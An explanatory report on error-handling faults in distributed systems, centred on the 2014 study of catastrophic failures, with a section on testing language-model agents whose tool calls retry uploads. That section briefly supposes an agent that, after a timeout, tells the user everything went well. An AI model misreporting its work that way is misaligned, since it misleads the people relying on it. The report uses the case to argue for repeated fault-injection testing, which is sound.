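# Faults during error handling as a source of catastrophic software failures, and what they imply for testing language-model agents

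## What is a fault during error handling?

A fault during error handling is something that goes wrong while a computer system is already dealing with an earlier problem. Large online services constantly run into problems such as worn-out disks, dropped network messages and wrong settings typed by operators, so programmers write extra code that runs only when such a problem occurs. When that code works, users don't notice the problem. Because the code rarely runs, a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years, and by the time the code does run, something else is already broken. Engineers know this difficulty from file systems and distributed databases. It now also arises with language-model agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by operating other software.

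People use "fault during error handling" loosely for three situations that have little in common except their timing. The error-handling code may contain a mistake, a new problem from outside may occur while correct error-handling code is running, or the repair itself may do damage. Evidence about one of these situations does not necessarily apply to the others.

### The basic terms

In an invented example, an accounting firm runs a small program every evening. The program sends the day's ledger, a single file, to a storage company's servers, waits up to ten seconds for a confirmation, and then deletes the local copy to save space. One evening a network switch starts dropping messages. Ten seconds pass without a confirmation, and the program's networking library reports a timeout. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, defines a timeout as the longest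 a program will wait for a request to finish, and a retry as sending the same request again.

Engineers describe such an evening as a chain of fault, error and failure. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual definitions. A *fault* is the initial root cause, such as a hardware malfunction, a software bug or a wrong setting. An *error* is the abnormal behaviour that the fault produces, such as an error code. A *failure* is a malfunction that users or operators notice. Here the broken switch is the fault and the timeout is the error. If an accountant cannot find the ledger the next morning, that is a failure. If the program sends the file again and it arrives, there is no failure, and the timeout is a *non-fatal error*, which is one that the system can survive if it responds correctly.

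Definitions of failure differ on whether someone has to notice it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest version of a vocabulary that a joint committee began in 1980. It counts a failure from the moment the delivered service departs from correct service, whether or not anyone has complained. By that definition the ledger's storage failed that night, whereas by the narrower one it failed when the accountant looked. The narrower definition suits studies that start from users' reports, and is the one used here.

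Yuan and colleagues define a *catastrophic failure* as one that prevents all or most users from using the system normally. In practice, this means that a whole cluster of machines goes down or hangs, or that all or most users lose their data. They exclude a bug that leaves every piece of data with too few backup copies, because users can still read and write. Losing one firm's ledger would not count either, but an outage that locked out most of the storage company's customers would.

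The *error handler* is the code that decides what to do after an error. In the ledger program, it might wait two seconds and send the file again. The *recovery path* is everything the system does only because a fault has occurred, which here includes the wait, the second upload and the check for a second confirmation. A recovery path can outlast the operation that went wrong. In *FATE and DESTINI*, Gunawi, Do and colleagues describe two tools for testing how storage systems recover. The tools keep recording after the interrupted write has finished. A broken write can leave leftover data that a background process clears later, and Gunawi and colleagues count that cleanup as part of the recovery.

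### A defect, a second fault, a harmful repair

Suppose the firm's programmer wrote a handler that logs "upload failed" and lets the program continue. The next line deletes the local copy. This does no harm on evenings when the network works. On the evening of the broken switch, the timeout triggers the handler, and the program then deletes the only copy of the ledger. This is a *handler defect*, a mistake in an error handler that has no effect until an error activates it. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant while it produces no error and active once it does.

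Yuan and colleagues found almost exactly this in HBase, a distributed database. HBase stores a table's data in regions and splits a region when it grows too large. During one split, an unreliable file system caused an exception, which is a program's signal that an error has occurred, and the handler only logged it. HBase had already removed its record of the old region but had not created the new ones, so users lost data. The developers fixed this by making the handler retry the split. In the study's sample, 92% of catastrophic failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors, as this one did.

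A sound handler for the ledger program would keep the local copy until a confirmation arrived, and would send the file again after the timeout. The ledger could still be lost if the firm's own disk failed halfway through the second upload. That loss would take two outside faults, because the retry would have succeeded if the disk had kept working, and the file would already have been safe on the storage company's servers if the switch had not failed. The disk failure is a *second fault*, a further outside fault that arrives during recovery from an earlier one.

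Whether anyone is to blame depends on what the designers promised. Avižienis and colleagues point out that every scheme for tolerating faults relies on assumptions about which faults will occur, and that some specifications include those assumptions. Aerospace engineers use terms such as "fail-operational/fail-safe", which means the system must keep working after one fault and remain safe after a second. A handler can meet a specification that covers only one fault and still lose the ledger when two occur.

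A second fault also needs a cause of its own. If the switch stays broken and the retry times out, there are two errors but only one fault. The taxonomy distinguishes single from multiple faults by whether there was one adverse physical event (or one harmful human action) or several. Several faults may still share an origin, as when a power surge damages both the switch and the disk. Builders of testing tools pay special attention to pairs in which the second fault can occur only at a point the program reaches because of the first, such as the second upload.

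The books can also end up wrong in a third way, without a dying disk or a careless programmer. The switch may have let the ledger through and dropped only the confirmation. The program cannot distinguish this from a lost ledger, so it sends the file again. The storage company's server keeps both copies, and the next morning the firm's totals count a day's sales twice. The retry was a *harmful recovery action*, even though the handler did what its author intended and nothing else broke. As the Amazon Builders' Library article warns, a timeout does not show that the requested action never took place.

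The usual remedy is to make the action *idempotent*, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes how to do this with a token that the client attaches to the request and reuses on every retry. If the service receives the same token again, it returns its original answer without repeating the work. Without this mechanism, it is easy to carry out an action at most once (never retry) or at least once (retry until a confirmation comes), but hard to carry it out exactly once. The programmer therefore has to choose which error to risk, which for the accounting firm means a missing ledger under at-most-once or a duplicate under at-least-once. AWS's software kit for multi-step programs defaults to at-least-once, so an interrupted step runs again, and its documentation warns that this is safe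 only for idempotent operations.

Retries can also harm other people's systems. The Amazon Builders' Library article describes a request that passes down a stack of five services to a database, with three tries at each layer. If the database begins to struggle and every layer retries independently, the load on the database rises by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. The database may then never recover, even though each handler looks prudent on its own.

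In other cases, the problem is what the first attempt left behind. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied 70 retry bugs in open-source Java systems. In one, HBase failed partway through creating a set of files and started over. It did not delete the files from the first attempt, so every attempt to write them again also failed. In another, the data-processing system Spark restarted a stage that had stopped responding but was still running. Both copies updated the same record, which corrupted it and left jobs stuck.

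These last two cases show that the boundary is not sharp. Stoica and colleagues classify them as bugs in how the program retries, which makes them handler defects as well, and one could fairly blame the firm's programmer for resending something that was not safe to resend. The distinction is still useful because we cannot tell whether a retry does harm by reading the handler alone. The same code does harm only when the storage service fails to recognise repeated requests.

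### Where the words mislead

Real incidents mix these situations. Gunawi and colleagues give an example from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores several copies of each block of data on different machines. A client was writing a block through a chain of three machines when the third crashed. The client should have dropped the third machine and continued with the other two. Because of a bug, it dropped the healthy second machine and kept the crashed third. After failing to reach the third, it continued with the first alone. If the first machine crashes at this point, no valid copy remains. The data loss requires both a handler defect and a second fault, but Gunawi and colleagues found the defect after a single crash by comparing the machines that should have held a copy with the machines that did.

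The field's vocabulary makes such cases harder to sort. Gunawi and colleagues write "failure" for the crashes, disk breakdowns and network splits that they inject, and FATE itself stands for "Failure Testing Service". Their "multiple failures" are multiple faults in the terms used above. This usage is common in the testing literature, and there is a reason for it. As Avižienis and colleagues explain, a component's failure is a fault for the larger system that contains it. For example, a disk's manufacturer would call a dead disk a failure, but it is a fault for the program that was writing to it.

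Yuan and colleagues use a more misleading phrase when they attribute their catastrophic failures to "more than one fault triggering". They mean the initial fault plus the mistake in the handler, though the phrase sounds like two outside disturbances. Their usage is correct under the taxonomy, which counts a coding mistake as a fault. But a reader who compares this phrase with the "multiple failures" of FATE and DESTINI could easily conclude that the two papers measured the same thing. It is safer to use "handler defect" for the mistake in the code and "second fault" for the further disturbance from outside.

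### What a test has to do

*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. A tester of the ledger program could unplug the switch, or skip the hardware and make the networking library report a timeout. A *test oracle* is the rule or record a tester uses to decide whether the outcome was correct. Fault injection achieves little without a good oracle. Gunawi and colleagues note that, without a specification of the expected behaviour, a test can automatically catch only problems that interrupt the test itself. Such a test would miss a duplicated ledger, which doesn't interrupt it. The tester also has to choose when to check, because a system halfway through recovery may temporarily break its own rules, and a check at that point would raise a false alarm.

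The three situations call for different injections and different oracles.

| Situation | What the tester injects | What the oracle checks | What would count as evidence from the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler defect | One fault, or just the error that activates the handler | Whether the handler does what it should: the local copy survives, the retry happens | Incident reports that trace the damage to a mistake in a handler |
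| Second fault | One fault, then another with its own cause before recovery ends | Whether the system keeps the promise it made for two faults | Incidents in which two separate outside events overlapped |
| Harmful recovery action | A fault that strikes after the action has taken effect | The state of the outside world: number of copies, number of payments, load on other services | Duplicates, leftover files or overload that appear only after a retry |

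The exact point where a tester injects a fault can change the test's result. Stoica and colleagues built a tool that throws an exception just before the program calls the operation it would retry. That placement works well for checking whether a program retries forever or without a pause. In the ledger program, it would hide the duplicate because the first upload would never be sent. To expose the duplicate, the tester has to let the ledger through and suppress the confirmation.

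### When a language model is part of the handler

In this report, an *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The model only produces text. To upload a file, for example, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names the upload tool and gives the file name and destination. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, runs the call and adds the result or error message to the text the model reads next.

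When an agent runs the ledger job, the error handler has two parts, the harness and the model. The harness may try the upload three times before any error message reaches the model. The model may then respond to the message by issuing the call twice more, and the harness tries three times for each call. The three calls produce nine upload attempts, by the same multiplication as in Amazon's stack of services. A tester who examines only the harness misses the model's part of the error handling.

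All three situations can arise with language-model agents. A harness that turns a timeout into an empty result, which the model then takes for success, has an ordinary handler defect. A second fault might occur in the tool that lists the remote folder, which the agent called only because the upload had timed out. Harmful repeats may be harder to prevent than in ordinary software. TinyFish's *Retries were built for a deterministic world*, a company newsletter and so a weak source, argues that a model may reason differently on its second attempt and choose another tool or sequence of actions, while an idempotency token works only if the repeated operation is the same. The argument seems plausible. If the model resends the ledger under a slightly different name and the harness issues a new token for what looks like a new request, the storage service cannot match the two requests.

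The word "defect" also fits the model's part of the handler less well, because nobody wrote the recovery path in advance. After the same timeout, the model might check the remote folder on one run, resend the file on the next, and on a third tell the accountant that everything went well. There is no single line of code to correct, and a bad response may appear only occasionally. The tester therefore has to inject the same timeout many times and count the bad responses, whereas one injected timeout would usually be enough to show whether the handler in the firm's original program deletes the ledger.

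## What did the 2014 study of catastrophic failures find?

The 92% figure is based on 48 incidents that Yuan and colleagues at the University of Toronto found among 198 user-reported failures in five open-source systems. The systems were HBase, HDFS, Cassandra (another distributed database), Hadoop MapReduce (which processes large data sets in parallel) and Redis (which stores data in memory). Many organisations ran these systems in production, and their designers meant all five to survive the loss of a single machine. The researchers wanted to learn how a fault in such a system occasionally causes an outage for all users.

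### How the researchers chose and read the failures

The failures came from the projects' public issue trackers, where users report problems and developers discuss and fix them. Yuan and colleagues kept tickets with priority "Blocker", "Critical" or "Major" that dated from 2010 or later, to exclude the systems' immature years. They dropped any ticket whose reporter was also the developer assigned to fix it, because such tickets probably came from in-house testing. Then they randomly drew 38 to 41 failures per system, although the pools differed in size. A Redis failure had about a 1 in 31 chance of selection and an HBase failure about 1 in 142, so percentages for all 198 sampled failures only roughly describe the 17,216 they were drawn from.

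Two inspectors studied each failure separately, using the same written scheme, and then agreed on a classification. They read the ticket, discussion, logs, source code and patch, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures. The diagnosis reports are public. *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*, by Yuan, Luo and colleagues, gives the root cause, symptoms, sequence of events and fix for each failure. Issue trackers contain relatively few configuration errors because users tend to take those to discussion forums, so the researchers draw no conclusion about which initial faults are most common.

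Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic. Nineteen involved actual or potential data loss, 17 an unexpected shutdown, nine a hang, two severe slowness and one a wrong result. The researchers assumed that operators had switched on automatic failover, which promotes a standby machine when the master dies, so they did not count an outage as catastrophic if it happened only because a master died with failover off.

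### What was wrong with the handlers

In 44 of the 48 cases, the software signalled an error that the system could have survived, but the handler responded wrongly or did nothing useful. The code failed to check for the error in only one case, which involved a Redis system call.

| Mistake in the handler | Share of the 48 | Number of failures (worked back from the share) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error, or only logs it | 25% | 12 |
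| Shuts the system down after catching too broad a class of errors | 8% | 4 |
| Has a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment where code should be | 2% | 1 |
| System-specific mistake that causes the failure whenever the faulty code runs | 23% | 11 |
| System-specific mistake that appears only in unforeseen circumstances | 34% | 16 |
| No mistake in the handler | 8% | 4 |

The HBase region split described earlier is an example of an ignored error, because the handler only logged the exception that the unreliable file system caused. Apache's *When split doing offlineParentInMeta encounters error, it'll cause data loss*, a ticket about a similar HBase bug, explains how to reproduce the data loss. The first step is to add a line to HBase that throws an exception just after it takes the old region offline, so the test doesn't require a real file system failure.

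All four premature shutdowns came from handlers that caught too many types of exception. In Java, a handler written for a general type of exception also catches all of its more specific subtypes. In HDFS, for example, each storage machine (a data node) registers with the name node, which tracks where files are. The developers wanted a data node to exit if its software version was incompatible, but they wrote the handler for Throwable, the most general type. When a glitch in the name node made registration throw a different exception, every data node caught it and exited, and the file system went down. The developers added a separate handler that retries after that particular exception. Yuan and colleagues still consider the repaired code bad practice, because the handler for Throwable remains and a later change may cause it to catch another harmless exception.

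The one "TODO" case was in MapReduce, where the Resource Manager allocates the cluster's machines to jobs. After a rare restart of the Resource Manager, the handler logged a message about shutting down but didn't clean anything up. Jobs hung on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user who reported the problem had to log in to each machine to kill leftover processes.

A reviewer could have spotted these 17 mistakes without knowing anything about the system. Recognising another 11 required some knowledge of the system, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed them. Full *statement coverage* of the handlers, meaning tests that run every statement in them at least once, would therefore have caught all 11.

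One of these was an HBase failure that began when the master moved a region from server A to server B. Server B opened the region, but died while the master was recording this in ZooKeeper, a separate service that holds the cluster's shared state. The master gave the region to server C, which opened it as well. The master's original attempt to record the region as open then failed with a KeeperException, because the region was already open. The exception's handler aborted, which took down the entire cluster. A tester who breaks machines at random might wait a very long time for this sequence, but one who starts from the handler can skip it by making the ZooKeeper call throw a KeeperException, which will take down the cluster every time.

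In the last 16 cases, the handler failed in a situation its developers had not anticipated. HDFS stores a checksum, a short number computed from the data, with each block so that a client can detect damage. A client that finds a mismatch reports that copy to the name node as corrupt and tries another. In one case, a client had faulty memory, so almost every block it read looked damaged. It reported one copy after another until the name node listed no valid copies of some blocks. The name node marked those blocks as unrecoverable without checking, and every other client lost access to data that was still intact on disk. Finding bugs like this one requires both close knowledge of the system and a good guess about how hardware might misbehave, and Yuan and colleagues offer no advice on how to do it.

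In *HDFS-1371. One bad node can incorrectly flag many files as corrupt*, Wang contributed a partial fix for what appears to be the same bug. With the patch, a client that can read at least one copy of a block reports the bad ones. If it fails on every copy, it reports nothing (unless there is only one copy), since the client itself may be faulty. The name node still doesn't check the reports it receives. In *NN and DN don't check whether corrupted blocks reported by clients are actually corrupted*, Sze later replied to an engineer who had seen another client with bad memory report good blocks as corrupt. Sze said that Wang's rule should have prevented this and asked whether the files had only one copy. The engineer had also found a code comment that the name node marks reported blocks as corrupt "for now" and might check them in the future.

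Faulty error handling did not cause the other four catastrophic failures. In three of them, servers mistakenly threw fatal exceptions, and all the clients correctly terminated in response. In the fourth, a bug disabled the caching of network-name lookups, which made the system extremely slow.

### What it takes to reproduce a failure

Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of the 198 failures require more than one input event, though 90% require no more than three. An input event is anything a tester could supply, such as starting a service (needed in 58% of failures), a write from a client (32%), an unreachable machine (24%) or a change of settings (23%). The order of events matters in 88% of the failures that need more than one.

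A failure can require several input events without any of them being a fault. In one HDFS failure, a user uploads a file and appends to it, and then an operator adds a machine to the cluster, all of which are normal operations. But the name node doesn't update the version number it keeps for the file's block after the append, so the machine that holds the block won't copy it to the new one, and the block is left with too few copies.

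Finding the right sequence is hard. Once a tester knows it, reproducing the failure is fairly easy:

- 98% of the failures need at most three machines, and 84% need at most two.
- 74% are *deterministic*, meaning that they always occur if the right events happen in the right order.
- 77% are reproducible with a *unit test*, a small automated test that a developer can run without a production cluster.
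- None depends on particular contents of the users' data.

These figures cover all 198 failures. Yuan and colleagues report the catastrophic failures separately only for the number of machines, and those results are almost identical to the results for all failures. (The rows in their table of deterministic failures add up to 145, not the printed total of 147, but this makes little difference.) About 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, but a tester can often force the relevant event. For example, a test can make HBase split a region without waiting for the region to grow.

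A unit test can reproduce even some failures that depend on timing. In one, a network error caused HBase's master to treat a live server as dead and begin recovering its data from its log. The server then came back, started a new log file and accepted new writes. The master handed the region to another server after recovering only the old log, so the new writes were lost. The developers wrote a test that runs three processes as a miniature cluster, carries out the steps in the order that caused the failure and counts the surviving writes. Of the 51 non-deterministic failures, 27 also depend on whether an input event comes before or after some internal step. Most of the others come from threads interfering with one another inside a program, which is much harder to control.

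The lost writes arose during recovery, when a server came back and clients behaved normally, so no second fault was necessary. Other HBase failures did involve a further external fault. *HBase-3446 Report*, which follows the format of the study's diagnosis reports, describes what happens when a server shuts down and the master has to reassign its regions. The master first waits until it can reach the server that holds the META table, the index of where each region is, and retries if the connection fails. It then reassigns the regions one at a time, consulting META for each. If the META server drops out after the initial check, an exception travels up to a general handler that only logs it. The reassignment stops and users lose the regions. The developers had assumed that the META server would stay up after the check.

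*HBase-3722* is an even clearer case of a second fault occurring during recovery from a first. The active name node crashed, and a region server crashed while the backup name node was still taking over. HBase's master tried to process the crashed server's log and failed. Because of a defect in the error handler, it then skipped the log, and a lot of data was lost. Yuan and colleagues do not count how many of their 44 cases resemble this one. The 92% includes failures that needed one outside fault and may include some that needed two, so it can't be used to estimate how often second faults bring systems down.

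The researchers conclude that testers should start from each error handler and work backwards to a test that reaches it. They doubt that injecting faults into a running system will find many of the remaining bugs.

### Aspirator

To find out how common the simplest mistakes were, Yuan and colleagues wrote Aspirator, a *static checker*, which is a program that examines other programs without running them. For every instruction that can throw an exception, Aspirator finds the handler that would catch it. It issues a warning in three situations:

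- The handler is empty or only writes to the log.
- The handler contains "TODO" or "FIXME" in a comment.
- The handler catches a general type that may cover several specific exceptions, and then shuts the program down.

An empty handler can be harmless if the program deals with the problem a few lines later. Aspirator therefore gives no warning if the code that might fail sets a variable and the code just after the handler checks that variable. The researchers also configured Aspirator to ignore missing-file exceptions, most of which do not indicate a real error, and exceptions thrown while a program is shutting down.

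Yuan and colleagues estimate that Aspirator would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java, or about 13 of 40, if the developers had fixed what it found. The researchers had derived its rules from those same failures, so this isn't an independent test. They also ran Aspirator on the latest stable versions of nine systems, including Hive, Spark and the web server Tomcat, which was a more informative test. It examined 36,745 handlers and took less than 15 seconds per system on a laptop. The researchers sorted the warnings into 121 bugs, 379 bad practices and 115 false positives. Most of these systems already used other static checkers.

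A "bug" here is a handler that could cause a failure if the exception ever occurred. In HBase, for example, a server that could not release a lock on a table logged the problem and carried on, which could have blocked every other server that needed the table. In HDFS, the code that replays recent changes after a restart had an empty handler, so an error there could have silently discarded data. A "bad practice" is a warning whose consequences the researchers could not determine without knowing the system better, so some may be harmless. The count of 121 is evidence that careless handlers were easy to find in mature software, but it doesn't show how many outages they would have caused, because nobody measured how often the exceptions occur in real use.

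The developers' responses are a useful check on the researchers' judgement. Yuan and colleagues reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70 but had not yet fixed them, and rejected 17. HBase's developers opened a critical ticket to review their code in light of the paper (Stack, *Review in source the paper "Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures"*), and Ding Yuan, the paper's first author, attached a patch and lists of warnings. St.Ack (2014) proposed on the developers' mailing list that they work through the study's catastrophic failures before releasing version 1.0.

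Cassandra had the fewest bugs per handler, two in 4,365, and also the fewest catastrophic failures in the sample, two in 40. Yuan and colleagues note that the two coincide and credit Cassandra's practice of passing exceptions up to a few central handlers. The link between bugs per handler and catastrophic failures is weaker in the other systems. HDFS had nearly three times as many bugs per handler as HBase (24 in 2,652 against 16 in 4,995), but 22% of its sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 51% of HBase's.

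### Why programmers neglect error handlers

Yuan and colleagues suggest four reasons, based on developers' replies and comments in the code. These are informed guesses, because the study did not survey programmers.

Some developers don't consider the errors important. One replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Others believe the exception cannot happen. An HBase programmer had written "Will never happen" in an empty handler for code that builds a time range from a timestamp to the timestamp plus one. The code throws an exception if the end comes before the start. This can happen because computers store integers in a limited number of bits, so adding one to the largest possible value wraps around to a negative number. Ignoring the exception could have lost data.

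Handling an error properly can also be difficult. Exceptions often come from other people's poorly documented libraries, and a programmer may not know what caused one or what state it left behind. A comment in CloudStack, a system for managing cloud servers, reads "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." The last reason is that programmers facing deadlines put new features ahead of error handling. The researchers admitted doing this themselves after Aspirator found five empty handlers in its own code.

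Java may contribute to the problem. A Java program won't compile unless it handles certain exceptions or declares that it passes them on. George V. Neville-Neil, writing as KV in a 2017 column for *ACM Queue*, argues that a hurried programmer gets around this rule with a placeholder and a promise to return later. That would explain why developers in the study rarely failed to check for errors but often had no good response to them. The rule might also lead to better handlers when programmers have time. The study has no comparison that would settle the question, since all five systems except Redis were written in Java.

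### How much weight the 92% can bear

The sample of catastrophic failures is small. Yuan and colleagues give a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points, but that applies to all 198 failures. For 44 out of the 48 catastrophic failures, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 97% (by Wilson's method, which suits proportions close to 100%), so even the lower end is a large majority.

The finding holds without HBase, which supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. The paper does not break down the mishandled cases by system, but even if all four exceptions to the pattern were among the other 27 failures, mishandled errors would account for 23 of them, or 85%. With so few cases, the interval widens to roughly 68% to 94%.

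Yuan and colleagues found that 92% of catastrophic failures involved mishandled errors. This is not the probability that a mishandled error leads to a catastrophe, but we can estimate that probability within the sample because they also reported that 25% of the 150 other failures, or about 38, involved mishandled errors.

| | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Total | Share catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
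| Error mishandled | 44 | about 38 | about 82 | about 54% |
| No mishandling | 4 | about 112 | about 116 | about 3% |
| All failures | 48 | 150 | 198 | 24% |

A failure in the sample was thus about 16 times as likely to be catastrophic if it involved mishandling an error. This comparison is more informative than the 92% alone because it shows that mishandling was much less common among the milder failures.

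Neither 54% nor 3% applies to software in general. The sample included only failures that somebody noticed and the project gave a high enough priority. When a handler dealt with an error correctly, there was usually nothing to report, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their findings. Mishandled errors that did no visible harm also went unreported. If we could count every mishandled error, the share that ended in catastrophe would almost certainly be far below 54%. The 92% is less skewed because it starts from catastrophes, which people tend to notice. But we can't infer from it how often handlers fail, or whether a line of code in a handler is more likely to be wrong than a line elsewhere.

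The choice of systems probably also pushed the figure up. All five have mechanisms to keep the service running when one component fails, and much of the code in those mechanisms is error handling. If the whole service goes down anyway, something in them has often gone wrong, so a high percentage is less surprising. It was not inevitable, because a bug that never raises an explicit error can also stop a service, as the one that switched off the lookup cache nearly did. Yuan and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other kinds of distributed system, such as telephone networks or scientific computing.

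A more basic objection is that the label "incorrect error handling" may fit almost any bug, because an error handler in a large distributed system can call a great deal of other code. Yuan and colleagues reply that many of the bugs are visible in the handler itself, and that there are not many handlers to inspect, with only 2,652 in HDFS. The inspectors also applied the label to only a quarter of the milder failures, when they should have applied it to most of them if it fitted nearly everything. This evidence would be stronger if they had classified the handling without knowing how each failure ended, but the paper does not mention any such precaution.

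The researchers' reply is most convincing for the simple mistakes. It is less convincing for the 16 complex cases, where it takes judgement to decide what counts as part of the handler. In the case of the client with faulty memory, the flaw was in the name node's rule for accepting reports of damage, which could equally be called a design error. Excluding the complex cases leaves 28 of the 48 failures, or 58%, with an interval from about 44% to 71%. A code review or a test of the handler would probably have caught these 28.

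## Do other studies of software failures agree?

Researchers who studied an older operating system also found that faulty recovery caused more than its share of the worst failures, but the proportion was much lower than 92%. Some of the difference is probably real. Comparisons with newer studies are harder, because each team collected failures and defined "severe" in its own way, and often calculated a different kind of percentage.

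### IBM's mainframes

In *Software defects and their impact on system availability* (1991), Sullivan and Chillarege examined defects reported between 1986 and 1989 in MVS, an operating system for IBM mainframes. Faulty recovery caused 21% of the failures and 36% of the high-impact ones. In the 2014 sample of failures in distributed systems, mishandled errors played a part in about 41% of all failures (82 of 198) and 92% of the catastrophic ones. The share rises with severity in both studies, by a factor of 1.7 in MVS and 2.2 in the distributed systems, but faulty recovery caused only a minority of the high-impact failures in MVS.

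Memory corruption was another cause of serious failures. Sullivan and Chillarege compared ordinary defects with "overlays", which make a program overwrite memory it shouldn't. Overlays had a much higher impact on average, and they came mainly from mistakes at boundary conditions and in allocating memory, not from bad timing. Java, the language of most of the 2014 systems, largely prevents programs from overwriting arbitrary memory. Error handling would therefore make up a larger share of the remaining severe failures, even if Java programmers handled errors no worse than IBM's did. Neither study can show how much of the gap this explains.

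In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (1995), Chillarege and Bassin followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of events that turned faults into failures changed. A percentage from one stage of a product's life, such as the mature years that the 2014 study covers, may therefore not hold for another.

An earlier study, *A Statistical Study of Hardware Related Software Errors in MVS* (Iyer and Velardi, 1983), analysed errors in MVS at Stanford University's computing centre. About 11% of the software errors were related to hardware problems, but these accounted for over 40% of the software failures. If every failure began as one of the counted errors, a hardware-related error was more than five times as likely as any other to end in a failure. MVS evidently recovered less well from hardware-related errors. Its recovery code was not necessarily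 wrong, since some hardware problems may leave nothing to recover.

These figures leave out the cases where recovery worked. *Software Fault Tolerance in Computer Operating Systems*, a NASA-hosted report, suggests from measurements and models that recovery routines almost doubled MVS's fault tolerance. The report also covers Tandem's computers, which ran important programs in pairs so that a backup could take over from the original. The pairs tolerated about 70% of the system-software defects that made a processor fail, although Tandem had intended them for hardware faults. They often worked because the backup's state and sequence of events differed from the original's, so the same defect was not triggered again. Recovery code can therefore prevent many more severe failures than it causes, even if it causes a third of those that occur.

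### Bugs that need a crash

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, studied 103 bugs in ZooKeeper, MapReduce, Cassandra and HBase. They started from an existing database of important issues reported between January 2011 and January 2014, and kept only bugs that required at least one machine to crash. Every bug in the sample therefore concerns recovery in some way, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of severe failures recovery causes.

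Gao and colleagues' study of 103 recovery bugs helps estimate how often such bugs are severe. Eleven took down the whole cluster, and another 22 caused lost, inconsistent or out-of-date data. Even if all 22 had affected most users' data, only 33 bugs, or 32%, would have been catastrophic by the 2014 definition. In the 2014 sample, about 54% of the failures that involved a mishandled error were catastrophic. The way the samples were chosen could explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues tried to remove tickets from in-house testing in the 2014 study, while Gao and colleagues describe no such filter, so their sample may contain more bugs that developers caught before they affected users.

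"Crash recovery bugs" also include defects outside error handlers. In 17 of the bugs, the program had failed to back up its data properly before the crash. One of these came from the order of two routine steps in MapReduce, where an Application Master supervises each job. After finishing a job, the Application Master deleted its working directory and then reported to the Resource Manager that it was done. If it crashed between these two steps, the Resource Manager started a replacement, which failed because the directory was gone.

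Another MapReduce bug is closer to the pattern in the 2014 study. A machine crashed while committing a task's results, which left the task's identifier on a list of commits in progress. The Application Master restarted the task on another machine but did not clear the list, so it rejected the new commit. Gao and colleagues classify each bug by the first mistake in the chain, even if a later mistake during recovery caused the visible failure. Yuan and colleagues asked whether the system had mishandled an explicit error. The two teams could therefore agree on every event in a ticket and still classify it differently.

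Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Gao's team counted second faults. A single crash was enough to reproduce 76 of the 103 bugs. In 15 (15% of the sample, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 23%), a new crash occurred during recovery or just as it began. In seven of these, the machine carrying out the recovery crashed. For example, after an HBase server crashed, a second server locked the first server's regions in ZooKeeper so that it could take them over. The second server then crashed before releasing the lock, and the regions stayed locked forever. The second server held that lock only because the first had crashed, so crashing either server alone would not have revealed the problem.

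In the other eight bugs, a different machine crashed during recovery. One of them was the HBase failure described earlier, in which the META server dropped out.

Developers found these bugs hard to fix even once they understood them. Twelve of the fixes were incomplete: two overlooked some cases, four introduced new bugs, and six only made the original bug less likely. One of those six was for a MapReduce job that could not restart if the system crashed after writing one recovery file but before writing another. The developers moved the two writes closer together, which made a crash between them less likely but still possible.

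### Machines that cannot reach each other

A network partition leaves machines running but unable to communicate. Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, studied 136 failures that partitions caused in 25 systems. They took 88 from issue trackers and 16 from reports by Jepsen, a testing project, and found the other 32 with their own testing tool. They rated 80% of the failures as catastrophic, compared this with the 24% that Yuan and colleagues reported, and concluded that partitions are more dangerous than other causes of failure.

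The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two studies define "catastrophic" differently. Alquraan and colleagues call a failure catastrophic if it breaks one of the system's guarantees or crashes the system. This includes a *stale read*, in which a user receives an old value from a database that guarantees the latest one. Stale reads made up 13% of the failures they studied, and one that affected only a few users would not have counted as catastrophic in Yuan and colleagues' 2014 study. In a footnote, Alquraan and colleagues call their own definition more conservative because, they say, Yuan and colleagues count the crash of a single machine or the loss of a single copy of data. However, Yuan and colleagues' stated definition excludes both.

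The 80% is also slightly uncertain. The breakdown by type of damage adds up to 79.5%, but the breakdown by system gives 104 catastrophic failures out of 136, or 76%. The researchers provoked 32 of the failures themselves and rated 30 of those catastrophic. Without them, 74 of the remaining 104 failures were catastrophic, or 71%, which is still a large majority by the researchers' definition. But this is the share of *partition* failures that were severe, whereas the 92% is the share of *severe* failures that involved a mishandled error, so neither figure is evidence for or against the other.

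The examples are more useful than the percentage because they show that recovery can go wrong even when the handler isn't careless. In one MapReduce failure, a partition cut the link between an Application Master and the Resource Manager, but both could still reach the rest of the cluster. The Application Master finished its work and sent the user the result. The Resource Manager received no messages from it, treated it as dead and started another, which repeated the work and sent a second result. Restarting the work would have been the right response to a crash, but it was harmful here because the first Application Master was still alive.

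MongoDB, a database, had a similar problem with elections. Suppose copy A of the data is the leader, copy B is its backup, and a third process called the arbiter breaks ties. A partition separates A from B, but both can still reach the arbiter. B therefore starts an election and wins, and the arbiter tells A to step down. After missing three signals from B, A starts another election and becomes leader again. The two keep replacing each other until the partition ends, and MongoDB serves no requests during elections.

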